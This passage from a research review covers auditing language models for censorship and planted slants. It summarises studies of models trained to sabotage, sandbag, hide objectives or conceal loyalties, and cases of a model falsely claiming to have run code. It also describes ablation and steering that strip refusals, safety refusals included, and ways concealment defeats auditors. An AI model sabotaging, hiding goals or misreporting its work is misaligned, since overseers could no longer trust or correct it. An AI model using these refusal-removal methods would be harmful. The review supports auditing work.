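| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 83.3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 78.8% |

Phi-4-mini and GLM-4 were also the models that produced the least propaganda in Frank's human-coded Chinese answers. Censorship training may make a model recognise these subjects more consistently through its middle layers. If so, that consistency would be a more useful sign than the peak score, but the pattern rests on very few models and needs to be tested on new ones.

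A probe that generalises is detecting something the sensitive questions share, but that may not be their sensitivity. All of Frank's sensitive questions concerned China's ruling party or its history, and the controls did not, so a probe that only detected the topic of China could also generalise. Harmless questions about China would be better controls. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) included 562 such questions and 579 sensitive ones in one of their training sets.

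Recognising a subject is also different from knowing the facts about it. A question about Tiananmen contains the word "Tiananmen", and a probe may be detecting little more than that. The same doubt applies to *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), which found that probes could still detect a concept when models were told not to mention it. The probes scored 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The effect was strongest at layer 3, where a model has done little more than process the individual words. Because the instruction normally names the forbidden concept, the study also tested instructions that only hinted at it.

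Frank ranks evidence from inside a model in four levels:

| Level | What the researcher finds | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | A probe sorts the prompts it trained on | Almost nothing, if there are more dimensions than prompts |
| Generalisation | A probe sorts prompts on a subject it never saw | The model represents something that the subjects share |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes the answers | What the probe found affects behaviour |
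| Manner of failure | The altered model goes wrong in a particular way | What else the altered activations carried |

### Removing a direction

To intervene, researchers first need a direction, which is an arrow in the space of activations. The usual method is to average the activations for the sensitive prompts, subtract the average for the controls, and scale the result to length 1. Call this arrow *v*. The product h·v then measures how far a token's activations extend along it, and ablation subtracts that part:

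h' = h − α(h·v)v

Suppose there were only two dimensions, with h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0). Then h·v = 3. If α is 1, the result is (0, 4), and nothing remains along *v*. If α is 2, the result is (−3, 4), which extends just as far in the opposite direction. In general:

h'·v = (1 − α)(h·v)

The formula removes the direction only when α is exactly 1. Frank tested Qwen3-8B with values of 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20, and reports that refusals disappeared at 8. At that setting, the political part of the activations is seven times its original size and points the other way. Such a test can still show that the direction affects the answer, but a change that large may also make the model fail in ways unrelated to censorship.

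Researchers need controls to check whether an intervention ends refusals merely by disrupting the model in general. Frank applied the same intervention to five models using directions for sentiment and formality and a random direction, each at six layers. These controls did not end the refusals, which is evidence against general disruption as the cause.

| Model | Refusals before any change | Largest change from a control direction |
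|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 of 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 of 48 | 3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5 of 48 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3 of 48 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 2 of 48 | 2 |

According to Frank, removing the political direction eliminated every refusal in all five models. The effect is strong compared with the control for Qwen3-8B. For DeepSeek, it eliminated only two refusals, and a control direction also changed the count by two. In Phi-4-mini, a control direction raised the count from three to seven, a change of four, though Frank describes it as a single prompt changing.

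### How much the answers improved

The paper's main claim is that in three of four models, "you remove the censorship and the model simply answers ...", as Frank puts it. People coded 32 answers from each condition for the models other than Qwen3-8B. In the table, "confabulated" covers wrong events, wrong dates and generic filler.

| | Unaltered | Political direction removed | Safety direction removed |
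|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 46.9% | 53.1% | 43.8% |
| Partly accurate | 15.6% | 21.9% | 34.4% |
| Evasive | 18.8% | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| Confabulated | 15.6% | 12.5% | 6.2% |

Accurate answers rose from 15 to 17, and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. A difference of two answers in 32 could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.80 for accuracy). The gain was also not specific to politics. The unaltered models gave 20 accurate or partly accurate answers, the models without the political direction gave 24, and those without the safety direction, which Frank had built from harmful requests, gave 25.

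These models mostly gave usable answers after the intervention, but they had also done so before it. The questions were in English, in which the models seldom refused. In Chinese, the intervention would have had much more censorship to remove. People coded Chinese answers only from unaltered models and from models with a control direction removed, so those answers can't show whether removing the political direction reduces propaganda.

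The size of the effect on refusals also depends on how the researcher builds the direction. Ablating a direction built from Tiananmen questions alone cut Qwen3-8B's refusals on that subject from about 100 percent to zero. Ablating one built from all eight subjects in the larger question set cut refusals by only about 4 percentage points, from 23.6 percent. That small drop is hard to reconcile with the claim that political ablation eliminates refusal entirely.

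Another weakness of the Tiananmen result is that four of the eight test questions were also used to choose the intervention's strength. Frank repeated the test with separate questions and reports that this resolved the problem. But the unaltered model refused none of the ten new questions, two of which were about Tiananmen, so there were no refusals for the intervention to remove. At two of the six layers, the altered model refused one question that the unaltered model had answered.

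### False events in Qwen3-8B

Qwen3-8B reacted very differently from the other models. When the political direction was removed, it stopped refusing but described Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and Waterloo instead of the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period under Mao when criticism was allowed.

| Answer | Political direction removed (96 answers) | Safety direction removed (48 answers) |
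|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
| Wrong date | 20% | 6% |
| Generic filler | 14% | 2% |
| Garbled | 19% | 15% |
| Refusal | 0% | 35% |
| Evasion | 1% | 23% |
| Partly accurate | 0% | 13% |
| Accurate | 1% | 0% |

Frank says 72 percent of the answers contained a wrong event or date, but the rows for those two errors add up to 59 percent. The higher figure apparently includes generic filler.

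Frank's explanation is that Qwen3-8B stores its knowledge of the subject together with the instruction to censor it, so one intervention damages both. A simpler reading is that the direction mostly represents the subject itself. The intervention would then keep the model from detecting that a question is about Tiananmen, which it must do either to refuse the question or to answer it. That would also explain why a direction built from Tiananmen questions worked so well on Tiananmen and a broader one did not.

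The strength of the intervention probably contributed, since about a fifth of the answers were gibberish and they came from a range of settings. But it can't be the whole explanation, because removing the safety direction garbled almost as many answers without producing any wrong events.

A drop in refusals is a poor measure of success for this kind of experiment. By that measure, the intervention on Qwen3-8B was perfect, but only 1 percent of the answers were accurate.

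### Recognition without refusal

Frank's main example of a model that detects political content without acting on it is Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Probes could identify the sensitive questions, but the model refused none of them in English and about 6 percent in Chinese. Frank concludes that developers install censorship separately, as a learned link between recognising a subject and responding to it. The paper calls this link routing.

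The idea is plausible, but Yi is a weak example of it. Frank left Yi out of the main results because of problems with the data, and Yi is not among the nine models the paper scored for steering. By the paper's argument, a model that never refuses may still be giving propaganda.

In GLM-4, a probe scored 94.8 percent on new subjects, although the model's Chinese answers were mostly accurate and contained no propaganda. The same kind of probe scored 99 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, which answered almost every Chinese question with propaganda. An auditor therefore can't tell from a probe score which of the two models censors.

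### When an internal effect doesn't reach the answer

*How Alignment Routes*, the follow-up paper, looks for the parts of a model that turn recognition into refusal. It focuses on attention heads, small units in each layer that move information between tokens. The main experiment replaces one head's activations on a sensitive prompt with those from a matched harmless prompt, and also does the reverse. If the first change makes the model respond more as it does to the harmless prompt, and the second has the opposite effect, that head helps trigger the refusal.

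In Qwen3-8B, the best candidate among ten heads was in layer 17, just after the point where the model appears to recognise the subject. Swapping it closed only 1.13 percent of the gap between the two kinds of prompt, and the reverse swap opened only 0.34 percent. Disabling it weakened five of the six later heads tested, so *How Alignment Routes* describes it as a trigger for a process spread over many parts of the model.

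Measurements inside a model can be real without changing what a user sees. One study tested this in Phi-4-mini with harmful requests. People counted the refusals without knowing which version of the model had produced each answer.

| What the researchers altered | Refusals, of 33 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33 |
| The single most influential head | 32 |
| Five heads in the same layer | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |

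The head with the largest internal effect made almost no difference to the answers on its own, so an auditor who relied only on the internal measurement would have greatly overestimated its importance. The test covered only safety refusals. The political version of the experiment used an automated count, and *How Alignment Routes* treats the finer categories, such as refusals turning into evasions, as exploratory.

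### Separating political refusals from safety refusals

A model might use the same mechanism to refuse to discuss Tiananmen and to refuse to explain how to build a bomb. To test this, Frank measured the cosine of the angle between each model's political direction and its safety direction, where 1 means the directions coincide and 0 means they are at right angles. The cosine was close to zero in four of five models.

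Estimating these cosines reliably takes many prompts. Yi's cosine was 0.83 when Frank built the safety direction from 8 pairs of prompts, but 0.06 with 120 pairs. GLM-4's rose from −0.11 to 0.93, then fell to 0.16 when the political questions covered more subjects. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for the safety direction, but built the political directions from only 24.

García-Ferrero and colleagues tested the separation more directly. They compared the activations of a Qwen3-Next model with 80 billion parameters on political prompts it refused with its activations on thousands of other prompts. They then shifted the activations slightly away from refusal at several layers while the model wrote, and measured how often it refused 340 sensitive political prompts and 100 harmful ones. They did the same with two smaller models.

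| Model | Political: before | Political: after | Harmful: before | Harmful: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80B, reasoning | 92.4% | 23.8% | 99% | 99% |
| 4B, reasoning | 81.5% | 34.7% | 98% | 78% |
| 4B, standard | 89.1% | 32.7% | 99% | 55% |

García-Ferrero and colleagues could remove most political refusals from the large 80B model while leaving its safety refusals intact, so the two must be at least partly separate in that model. They could not do this in the smaller models. They suggest that larger models have the capacity to represent different kinds of refusal separately, but with only three models this is a guess. The 80B result also came from the best of eight configurations, and the other seven lowered safety refusals to between 81 and 92 percent.

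For the political results, the study's AI judge counted an answer as a refusal if it repeated the government's position, changed the subject or omitted information. The 92 percent is therefore closer to a total censorship rate than to a refusal rate, and the fall to 24 percent is more encouraging than a fall in open refusals would be. But these figures don't show how much steering there was before or after, and the study did not measure whether the new answers were accurate.

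Pushing the other way along the same direction, towards refusal, raised the 80B model's refusal rate on questions about politics around the world from 25 percent to as much as 72 percent, and modestly raised it on ordinary prompts. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), adding a direction that reliably controls a behaviour should induce that behaviour, and removing the direction should suppress it.

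Refusal probably has more than one such direction. García-Ferrero and colleagues argue this because theirs had sizeable values in many of the model's dimensions, but a single direction can have that property. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives better evidence. It reports finding 11 refusal directions in Google's Gemma-2-9B and changing the reason the model gave while the model still refused. After one such change, the model declined a request about taxidermy, saying that, as an AI, it couldn't perform actions in the real world. Auditors who sort refusals by their stated reason should keep in mind that this reason can easily change.

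### Reasoning that the model skips

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, found that skipped reasoning may be a marker of steering in three small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. These models skipped their written reasoning on at most 3 percent of harmless prompts and at most about 5 percent of harmful ones, but they usually skipped it on 1,455 prompts about subjects sensitive in China.

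| Model size | Skipped reasoning | Skipped and refused | Skipped without refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 59.8% | 24.8% | 35.0% |
| 7B | 75.3% | 31.5% | 43.8% |
| 32B | 74.8% | 41.6% | 33.2% |

The last column is the difference between the other two and shows what a search for refusal phrases would miss. Cyberey and Evans give this difference as "more than 44%", slightly above the highest of these figures. They report that the answers in this group often sounded like the government and that many concerned China's territorial claims, while the refused prompts more often concerned historical events and criticism of leaders.

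Naseh and colleagues also used blank reasoning to find R1's stock replies, and an auditor can see it without access to the model's internals. It clearly marks sensitive subjects. How well it marks steering is unknown, because Cyberey and Evans did not count the slanted answers among those with reasoning or those without. Auditors also can't use it on models that don't reason, and DeepSeek itself tells users how to force the reasoning to start.

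The researchers then looked inside the 7B model. After the marker that opens its reasoning, the model produces one line break if reasoning will follow and two if the reasoning will be blank. They used the difference between the probabilities of these two outputs as a score, used the score to find a direction inside the model, and pushed the model along it toward reasoning. Asked about Taiwan's independence, the unaltered model skipped its reasoning and supported the One-China principle. With a moderate push, it reasoned and acknowledged that the matter was complex. With a strong push, it recognised Taiwan as an independent nation.

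The model evidently contained more than the official line. But the strongest intervention produced a firm position on a disputed question, and there is no reason to treat that position as what the model "really" thinks. If researchers adjust the strength of the intervention until the answer looks right, they will get the answer they already had in mind.

### Looking for steering itself

Most of these studies build their directions from refusals or sensitive subjects. A marker of steering would have to activate for a slanted answer but not for a refusal or an accurate answer on the same subject.

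*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) offers the closest candidate for a feature that controls narrative steering. It compared the internals of different models and found a feature in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that it labels "Chinese government alignment". The researchers turned the feature up and down in steps while the model answered 30 neutrally worded questions, and an AI judge rated the answers for agreement with the government and for censorship. Using both ratings is the right design because a feature that controlled only narrative steering should change agreement much more than censorship. A harder test would be to measure the feature in an unaltered model and check whether it predicts which answers people call slanted.

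Detecting falsehood is related to detecting narrative steering but is a different task, because a steered answer can consist entirely of true statements. The falsehood detectors that Hollinsworth and colleagues ran on the prompts from Casademunt and colleagues separated clearly false answers from clearly true ones.

Research on political slant outside China also shows a limit of interventions. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models in 14 languages and found that the larger ones leaned further towards the libertarian left, most of all in English. The researchers could shift a model towards a chosen ideology by altering the output of certain attention heads. If researchers can shift an ordinary model in either direction, a successful shift is not evidence that the developer had already steered it.

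For now, reading the answers is the better way to find steering. Yang and colleagues examined answers that lacked the expected facts or got them wrong. Of the steered answers in this group, 57.0 percent involved fabricated or relabelled facts, compared with 12.9 percent of the others. Auditors can recognise that difference without access to the weights.

### Choosing between probing and asking

| | Behavioural test | Probe | Intervention |
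|---|---|---|---|
| What it can show alone | What the model answers, and how often | That the model represents two kinds of prompt differently | That a change inside the model changes the answer |
| Access needed | A chat window or programming interface | The weights | The weights, with software to alter activations |
| Main expense | Repeating questions and labelling answers | Writing good control prompts | Both of these, plus many trial settings |
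| Typical false alarm | General caution, ignorance or a judge's error taken for censorship | A word or an unrelated difference taken for a concept | Damage or a change of style taken for a change of view |

Probing small models is cheap, because the model only has to read each prompt and nobody has to label an answer. Probing an 80-billion-parameter model takes much more hardware. *How Alignment Routes* was self-funded and relied on volunteers for its labels.

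After an intervention, somebody still has to interpret the model's answer, and this becomes harder. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) documents models that became less formal, more repetitive or ambiguous after researchers altered their activations. One altered model replied that "(B) Yes is not correct", which could mean either that the answer was no or that the sentence itself was wrong. A judge that has to label such an answer may mistake a change of style for a change of opinion.

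Behavioural tests can sometimes replace a probe. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* asked models to classify the requests to learn whether they recognised political organising. *Don't Change My View* (2025) used general political questions to detect a bias that researchers had hidden in a model's instructions, without looking inside the model. Probes have an advantage when a model refuses to classify requests, as Doubao sometimes did, but Doubao is a commercial service whose internals outsiders can't access.

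If a probe shows that a model recognises a sensitive subject, but the model still answers accurately in every language and wording tested, the auditor should report that they found no censorship. The probe shows only that the model could treat the subject differently, which is true of almost any subject.

A finding that the answers are slanted remains valid even if the probe finds nothing. The probe may have read the wrong layer, or the model may have learned a one-sided account from its training text without handling the subject in any special way. Probes can also miss disguised questions. When *How Alignment Routes* encoded prompts with a substitution cipher, the peak signal in Qwen3-8B fell by 66 percent.

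An intervention can overturn a behavioural result when a model first answers that it has no information about an event and then, with its activations altered, gives correct names and dates that were not in the question. This shows that the model contained information its first answer left out. A wrong answer after an intervention doesn't show that the model lacked the information, because the intervention may have damaged the model, as it probably did with Qwen3-8B.

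## Trials on models whose slant was planted by researchers

When an auditor reports that a commercial model is slanted, there is no known answer to check the report against. Researchers therefore train a behaviour into a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. Cywiński and colleagues did this with single secrets, and others have done it with whole patterns of behaviour. Finding the planted behaviour counts as a hit, and failing to find it counts as a miss. If the trial also includes models with no planted behaviour, reporting one in them is a false alarm.

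*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small blind trial at Anthropic. Researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign versions. Petri, an automated auditing agent, produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who read Petri's reports and the most suspicious conversations identified all five models correctly within two hours. Tossing a coin for each model would give that result one time in 32.

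Petri's own reports and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but its overall summaries left this out, and the average scores obscured it because even the benign models misbehaved fairly often. An audit that publishes only an average steering score could similarly obscure a rare but blatantly steered answer.

The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide their sabotage, which made them easier to detect. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder auditing game with two models that deliberately did badly on certain tests and three that did not. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

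### The 2025 auditing game

In the best-known trial of this kind, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate. The model's hidden objective was to exploit these supposed biases, and the researchers then trained it to conceal that objective.

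*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the planted objective. Kocher and colleagues add that not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours of work.

Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that direct questioning never revealed the model's planted objective under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders could recover it. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into many separate features, which researchers can label by topic.

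People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that played it many times. Under realistic conditions, a single agent won 13 percent of the time, and it often lost because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42 percent. The most useful tools examined the model's internals and searched its training data by meaning, and an auditor with only a chat window has neither. Both percentages may be too high, because Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent.

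The task is much easier when the auditor knows what to look for. A second Anthropic agent received a description of a behaviour and wrote a test for it. In 88 percent of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most political audits are closer to this task, since the auditor already suspects the model of favouring a particular government's account.

Kocher and colleagues later tried a method that needed fewer resources on an open copy of the game's model. They fed ordinary web text to the altered model and the original, and recorded which next words the altered model favoured more than the original did. The list included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that one of the false beliefs concerned. The words pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. But "math" and "Tech" also counted as matches, and an auditor who didn't already know the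 beliefs could learn little from those. In a political audit, a word such as "Taiwan" would likewise identify a topic to investigate but not which way the model leaned.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A tool that works on one model with a planted behaviour may fail on another, so Sheshadri and colleagues built many. They chose 14 behaviours, among them flattery, scepticism about laws regulating AI, and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each one in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, training the model either on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

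An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. Every set included ordinary chat, and most added one other tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text continuation, with many varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model writing the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to answers, with the same help | 51.6% |
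| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of the three techniques above without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools did not require access to the model's internals, but their advantage depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Text continuation succeeded 86.6 and 82.6 percent of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents, but averaged only about 31 percent on those trained on conversations. A model that learned its behaviour from documents tends to reproduce similar documents when it continues plain text. On the hardest group, trained on conversations and with the stronger concealment training, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the agent perform worse.

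These rates don't account for false alarms. The agent could name ten possible behaviours at the end and succeeded if any one was right, so a successful run could contain nine false accusations. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the trials didn't measure how often the agent would accuse a clean model, which a regulator or journalist needs to know.

### Why a good tool may not help the agent

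Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools separately by checking whether their output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this check did not always help the agent.

Agents often left a tool unused, as in two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation. Other tools distracted them. After the alteration meant to increase honesty, models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and agents followed these false leads. Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers, the sparse autoencoder's output pointed to competitive programming, but agents still asked generic coding questions.

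Internal tools sometimes helped the agent find a slant. In one version of the model sceptical of AI laws, the agent found the slant in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, which highlighted features about regulation and criticism of government. But it found the slant in 15 of 16 runs with each of two tools that use a helper model, so even in this case it didn't need the weights.

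Newer tools are designed to make the altered model describe its own behaviour. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a success rate of 59 percent on the same 56 models, against 53 percent for the next-best method. That lead may have nearly disappeared, because Sheshadri and colleagues have corrected their models and now report 58.0 percent for text continuation. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), which proposes a competing tool, found that the earlier tool's success rate ranged from near-perfect to zero, depending on the behaviour and how the researchers had trained the model to show it.

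### Planted loyalties to a politician and a brand

The preference for Russia's interests is the AuditBench behaviour closest to narrative steering. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the project, it was also one of the behaviours that ordinary prompting often failed to bring out. When the slant doesn't appear in the answers an agent sees, the agent can't identify it.

Lamerton and Roger planted a narrower loyalty. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to encourage harmful acts that would benefit one politician, but only in particular circumstances. Auditors using fixed sets of test prompts found nothing when they didn't know who the politician was, even if they knew the circumstances. When they knew who the politician was, they occasionally detected the loyalty. Having another AI model read samples of the training data worked much better, but outside auditors rarely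 have that data.

In this trial, when the auditing agent had both the politician's name and the circumstances, it got loyal-looking answers from the smallest unaltered model more often than from the altered one. Without the unaltered models, the researchers could have counted such answers as evidence of planted loyalty. They also used a matched-pair design, repeating the test with other politicians' names.

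Auditors of Chinese models already know whose interests to ask about, whereas an auditor looking for loyalty to an advertiser, an owner or a foreign client would have to guess. A result from one narrow planted loyalty with a violent purpose is also weak evidence about everyday slants, which should appear far more often in ordinary conversation.

Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, planted a commercial preference for the soft drink Fanta in a small Llama model. They instructed one copy of the model to prefer Fanta, then trained a second copy to match its word probabilities on unrelated subjects. The second copy picked up the preference although the training text contained nothing about it, so a company that checked the text would have found nothing wrong. They did the same with a preference for owls.

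To detect a planted preference, researchers trained a very small add-on to make the original model imitate the suspect one. The add-on is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mostly learns the most consistent one and exaggerates it. Two auditing agents then each questioned the original model with the add-on in 30 separate sessions.

| Planted preference | Agent | Found in the suspect model | Found after exaggeration |
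|---|---|---|---|
| Fanta | Petri | 33% | 100% |
| Fanta | AuditBench's agent | 17% | 67% |
| Owls | Petri | 37% | 70% |
| Owls | AuditBench's agent | 13% | 30% |

The method needs the model from before the suspected change. It may also suit this kind of planting unusually well, because the add-on works much like the instruction that created the preference. With a common alternative to that add-on, Petri found the Fanta preference only 47 percent of the time. The researchers had also told Petri to look for preferences, so its search was not completely open-ended.

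### A slant planted with newspaper articles

Waight and colleagues also planted a slant, by training a copy of Llama 2 13b on state-scripted news. For comparison, they trained other copies on state-controlled but unscripted news about the same subjects and dates, or on general Chinese web text without either kind of news. They then gave every copy the same standard post-training in English and compared its answers to 144 questions about China with the original model's.

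All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to the Chinese government, so part of the change came simply from more Chinese text. Scripted news had the strongest effect, moving answers in the government's favour almost 80 percent of the time, with a margin of about 7 points. That figure doesn't measure how far the answers moved, but the replies to "Is China an autocracy?" give some idea.

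| Extra training, up to 64,000 documents | Answer, in brief |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| General Chinese web text | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a socialist democracy |

The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages that share some of its characters, such as Japanese. The English post-training did not remove the effect. Llama 2's original training included little Chinese, which may have made the model unusually easy to influence, although the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1.

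Commercial models were probably trained on similar articles. Waight and colleagues gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of phrases typical of state-coordinated news, and the models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of them word for word. In a separate test, nine research assistants compared unlabelled answers that GPT-3.5 gave in Chinese and in English. They judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3 percent of the time, but on questions unrelated to China they chose it about half the time.

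OpenAI had no obvious reason to favour Beijing, so state-written text in its web data is the more likely source of the slant. Filtering out official websites would not have solved the problem, because most of the text had spread to other sites. Only 12 percent of the matching documents in the open web collection came from known government or news sites.

### What planted slants imply about intent

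A consistent slant in a model's answers is therefore weak evidence that its developer chose it. The model could have absorbed the slant from web text or, as the Fanta experiment suggests, from a training data supplier without the developer's knowledge.

As with refusals, comparing languages can hint at where a slant came from but can't prove it. A slant that is strong in Chinese, weaker in Japanese and weaker still in English suggests that the model absorbed it from text, though a developer could also train a slant into only the Chinese answers.

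A developer can still be partly responsible for a slant it didn't intend. If a company finds the slant in its own tests and releases the model unchanged, it has chosen to leave the slant in. To show that choice, an auditor would need internal records or public statements as well as the model's answers.

### Whether planted slants resemble real ones

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that in many altered models, the planted material is unrealistically easy to detect from the activations. They fed web text unrelated to the planted material to 33 altered models and their originals, and compared each pair's activations on the first few tokens. In a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference pointed to words such as "culinary".

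An AI agent that could see these differences and ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91 percent of them. An agent that could ask 50 questions but couldn't see the internals identified it for 39 percent. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Every training example shares one theme, so the model learns to keep that theme active all the time.

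The traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data. When half the text was ordinary, the agents on average could no longer identify even the subject, although the mixing also weakened some of the planted beliefs. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects at once, left few traces or none. Political training in a commercial model is probably a small part of such a mixture, so internal tools that do well on planted models may do much worse on commercial ones.

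The AuditBench results fit this explanation. Internal tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training. Success stayed at about 34 percent on the matching models trained on conversations, half of which were ordinary. But those tools did not compare a model with its original, and better comparisons may reveal some of what dilution hides. Kocher and colleagues' word lists beat the activation method at every mixture they tried, up to two parts ordinary text to one part planted.

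Planting a behaviour can also leave accidental clues. Because of an error in the training data, AuditBench models with the stronger concealment training sometimes ended their answers with an invented user message. An auditor could have used these messages to recognise an altered model without learning anything about its planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found them in about a fifth of the conversations they checked, then retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

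Sometimes a planted behaviour is too weak for an auditor to be fairly blamed for missing it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) kept only seven of AuditBench's smaller Qwen models that clearly showed their behaviour, and the preference for Russia was not among them.

Kane and colleagues also tested their method on behaviours that nobody had planted. They train a small part of a model on blatant examples of a behaviour and expect the model to learn it more easily if it already has the tendency. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run computer code when it hasn't. With 5 percent of the adjustable parameters in use, this behaviour reached 64 percent of the level that full training produced. For angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an earlier search had not found in the model, the figure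 was zero. An auditor could try the same with government propaganda, but a model that had merely read a lot of state news might also learn it quickly.

Many real slants are easier to find than the planted ones, because nobody has trained the model to hide them. AuditBench's agent reliably found flattery through chat alone, since the flattery appeared in ordinary answers. The official slogans in Qwen's answers are just as visible. Trials with concealed behaviours are more informative about slants that appear rarely or only for certain users.

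Waight and colleagues' altered Llama models would be a more realistic test for the slants that most political audits look for. The models' slant came from real articles and affects many questions, and the researchers know exactly what extra text each copy was trained on. Auditors could receive the unlabelled copies together with the original and try to identify the one trained on scripted news.

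## Judging a model of unknown origin

Sometimes an auditor has a model but no developer's name, no training record and no list of topics to suspect. The auditor has to find out which family the model comes from, whether its answers are slanted, and whether anyone intended the slant. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A model built on Qwen may give neutral answers, and the developer of a slanted model may have unintentionally inherited the slant from a base model they downloaded.

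A model's ancestry suggests where to look first. Ozerov found that some retrained Qwen models lean less towards China than the originals, but that some of the original lean can remain. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case in a DeepSeek model that the American company Perplexity had retrained to remove its censorship. A compressed version, which stored each weight in 8 bits, refused ten groups of topics that the full version discussed. Perplexity had evaluated the full version but was serving the compressed one, a fault it fixed by April 2025. An auditor who didn't know the model came from DeepSeek would have had little reason to ask it about Chinese politics.

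### Tracing an anonymous model

A model's description of itself is poor evidence of its origin. In March 2026 an anonymous model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter. Its answers to Reuters described it as a Chinese model with training data up to May 2025, the same cutoff that DeepSeek's chatbot gave. Hunter Alpha was in fact an early version of a model from the phone maker Xiaomi.

Ox Alpha, which appeared on the same service on 20 August 2026, revealed even less. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) reports that users tried about 300 times to get it to name its maker and failed every time. Xi relied instead on technical details that the service couldn't easily hide. Only 6 of the 422 models in OpenRouter's catalogue had the same limits on input and output length.

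Xi then tested the tokenizer, the part of a model that splits text into tokens. Tokenizers differ in how they split long numbers, repeated letters and spaces, as davedean (2026) explains in *Identifying Pony Alpha*. Many interfaces report how many tokens a prompt used:

reported count = tokens in hidden instructions + tokens in the user's text

If two services share a tokenizer, the second term is the same for both, so the gap between their counts stays constant however long the text is. Ox Alpha reported 102 tokens for a short question and 198 for a long Chinese passage. GLM-5.3-Flash, which Xi tested after its release, reported 27 and 123, which is 75 fewer each time.

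Short prompts alone would have misled Xi, because three unrelated models also had a constant or nearly constant gap on short questions. On a set of 20 prompts, however, the gap for one of them ranged from 69 to 77.

The Chinese company Zhipu confirmed that Ox Alpha was its GLM-5.3-Flash, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). Xi's paper came out after the announcement, and its claim to have identified the GLM-5.3 line beforehand rests on dated files that Xi kept. But there is also public evidence from before the announcement, since SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) reported on 23 August that another developer's tool had matched the model to GLM-5.3 on six of nine tests. Other testers suspected Xiaomi, or thought the tokenizer was OpenAI's.

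A matching tokenizer doesn't show that one model's weights came from another's. GLM-5.3-Flash has a new architecture, and the older GLM-5.2 showed the same 75-token gap. A dishonest service can also forge its token counts. Xi built one that ran Kimi but reported GLM-5.3's counts, and it passed the tokenizer test. The deception was detectable only because the model called itself Kimi.

### Characteristic answers

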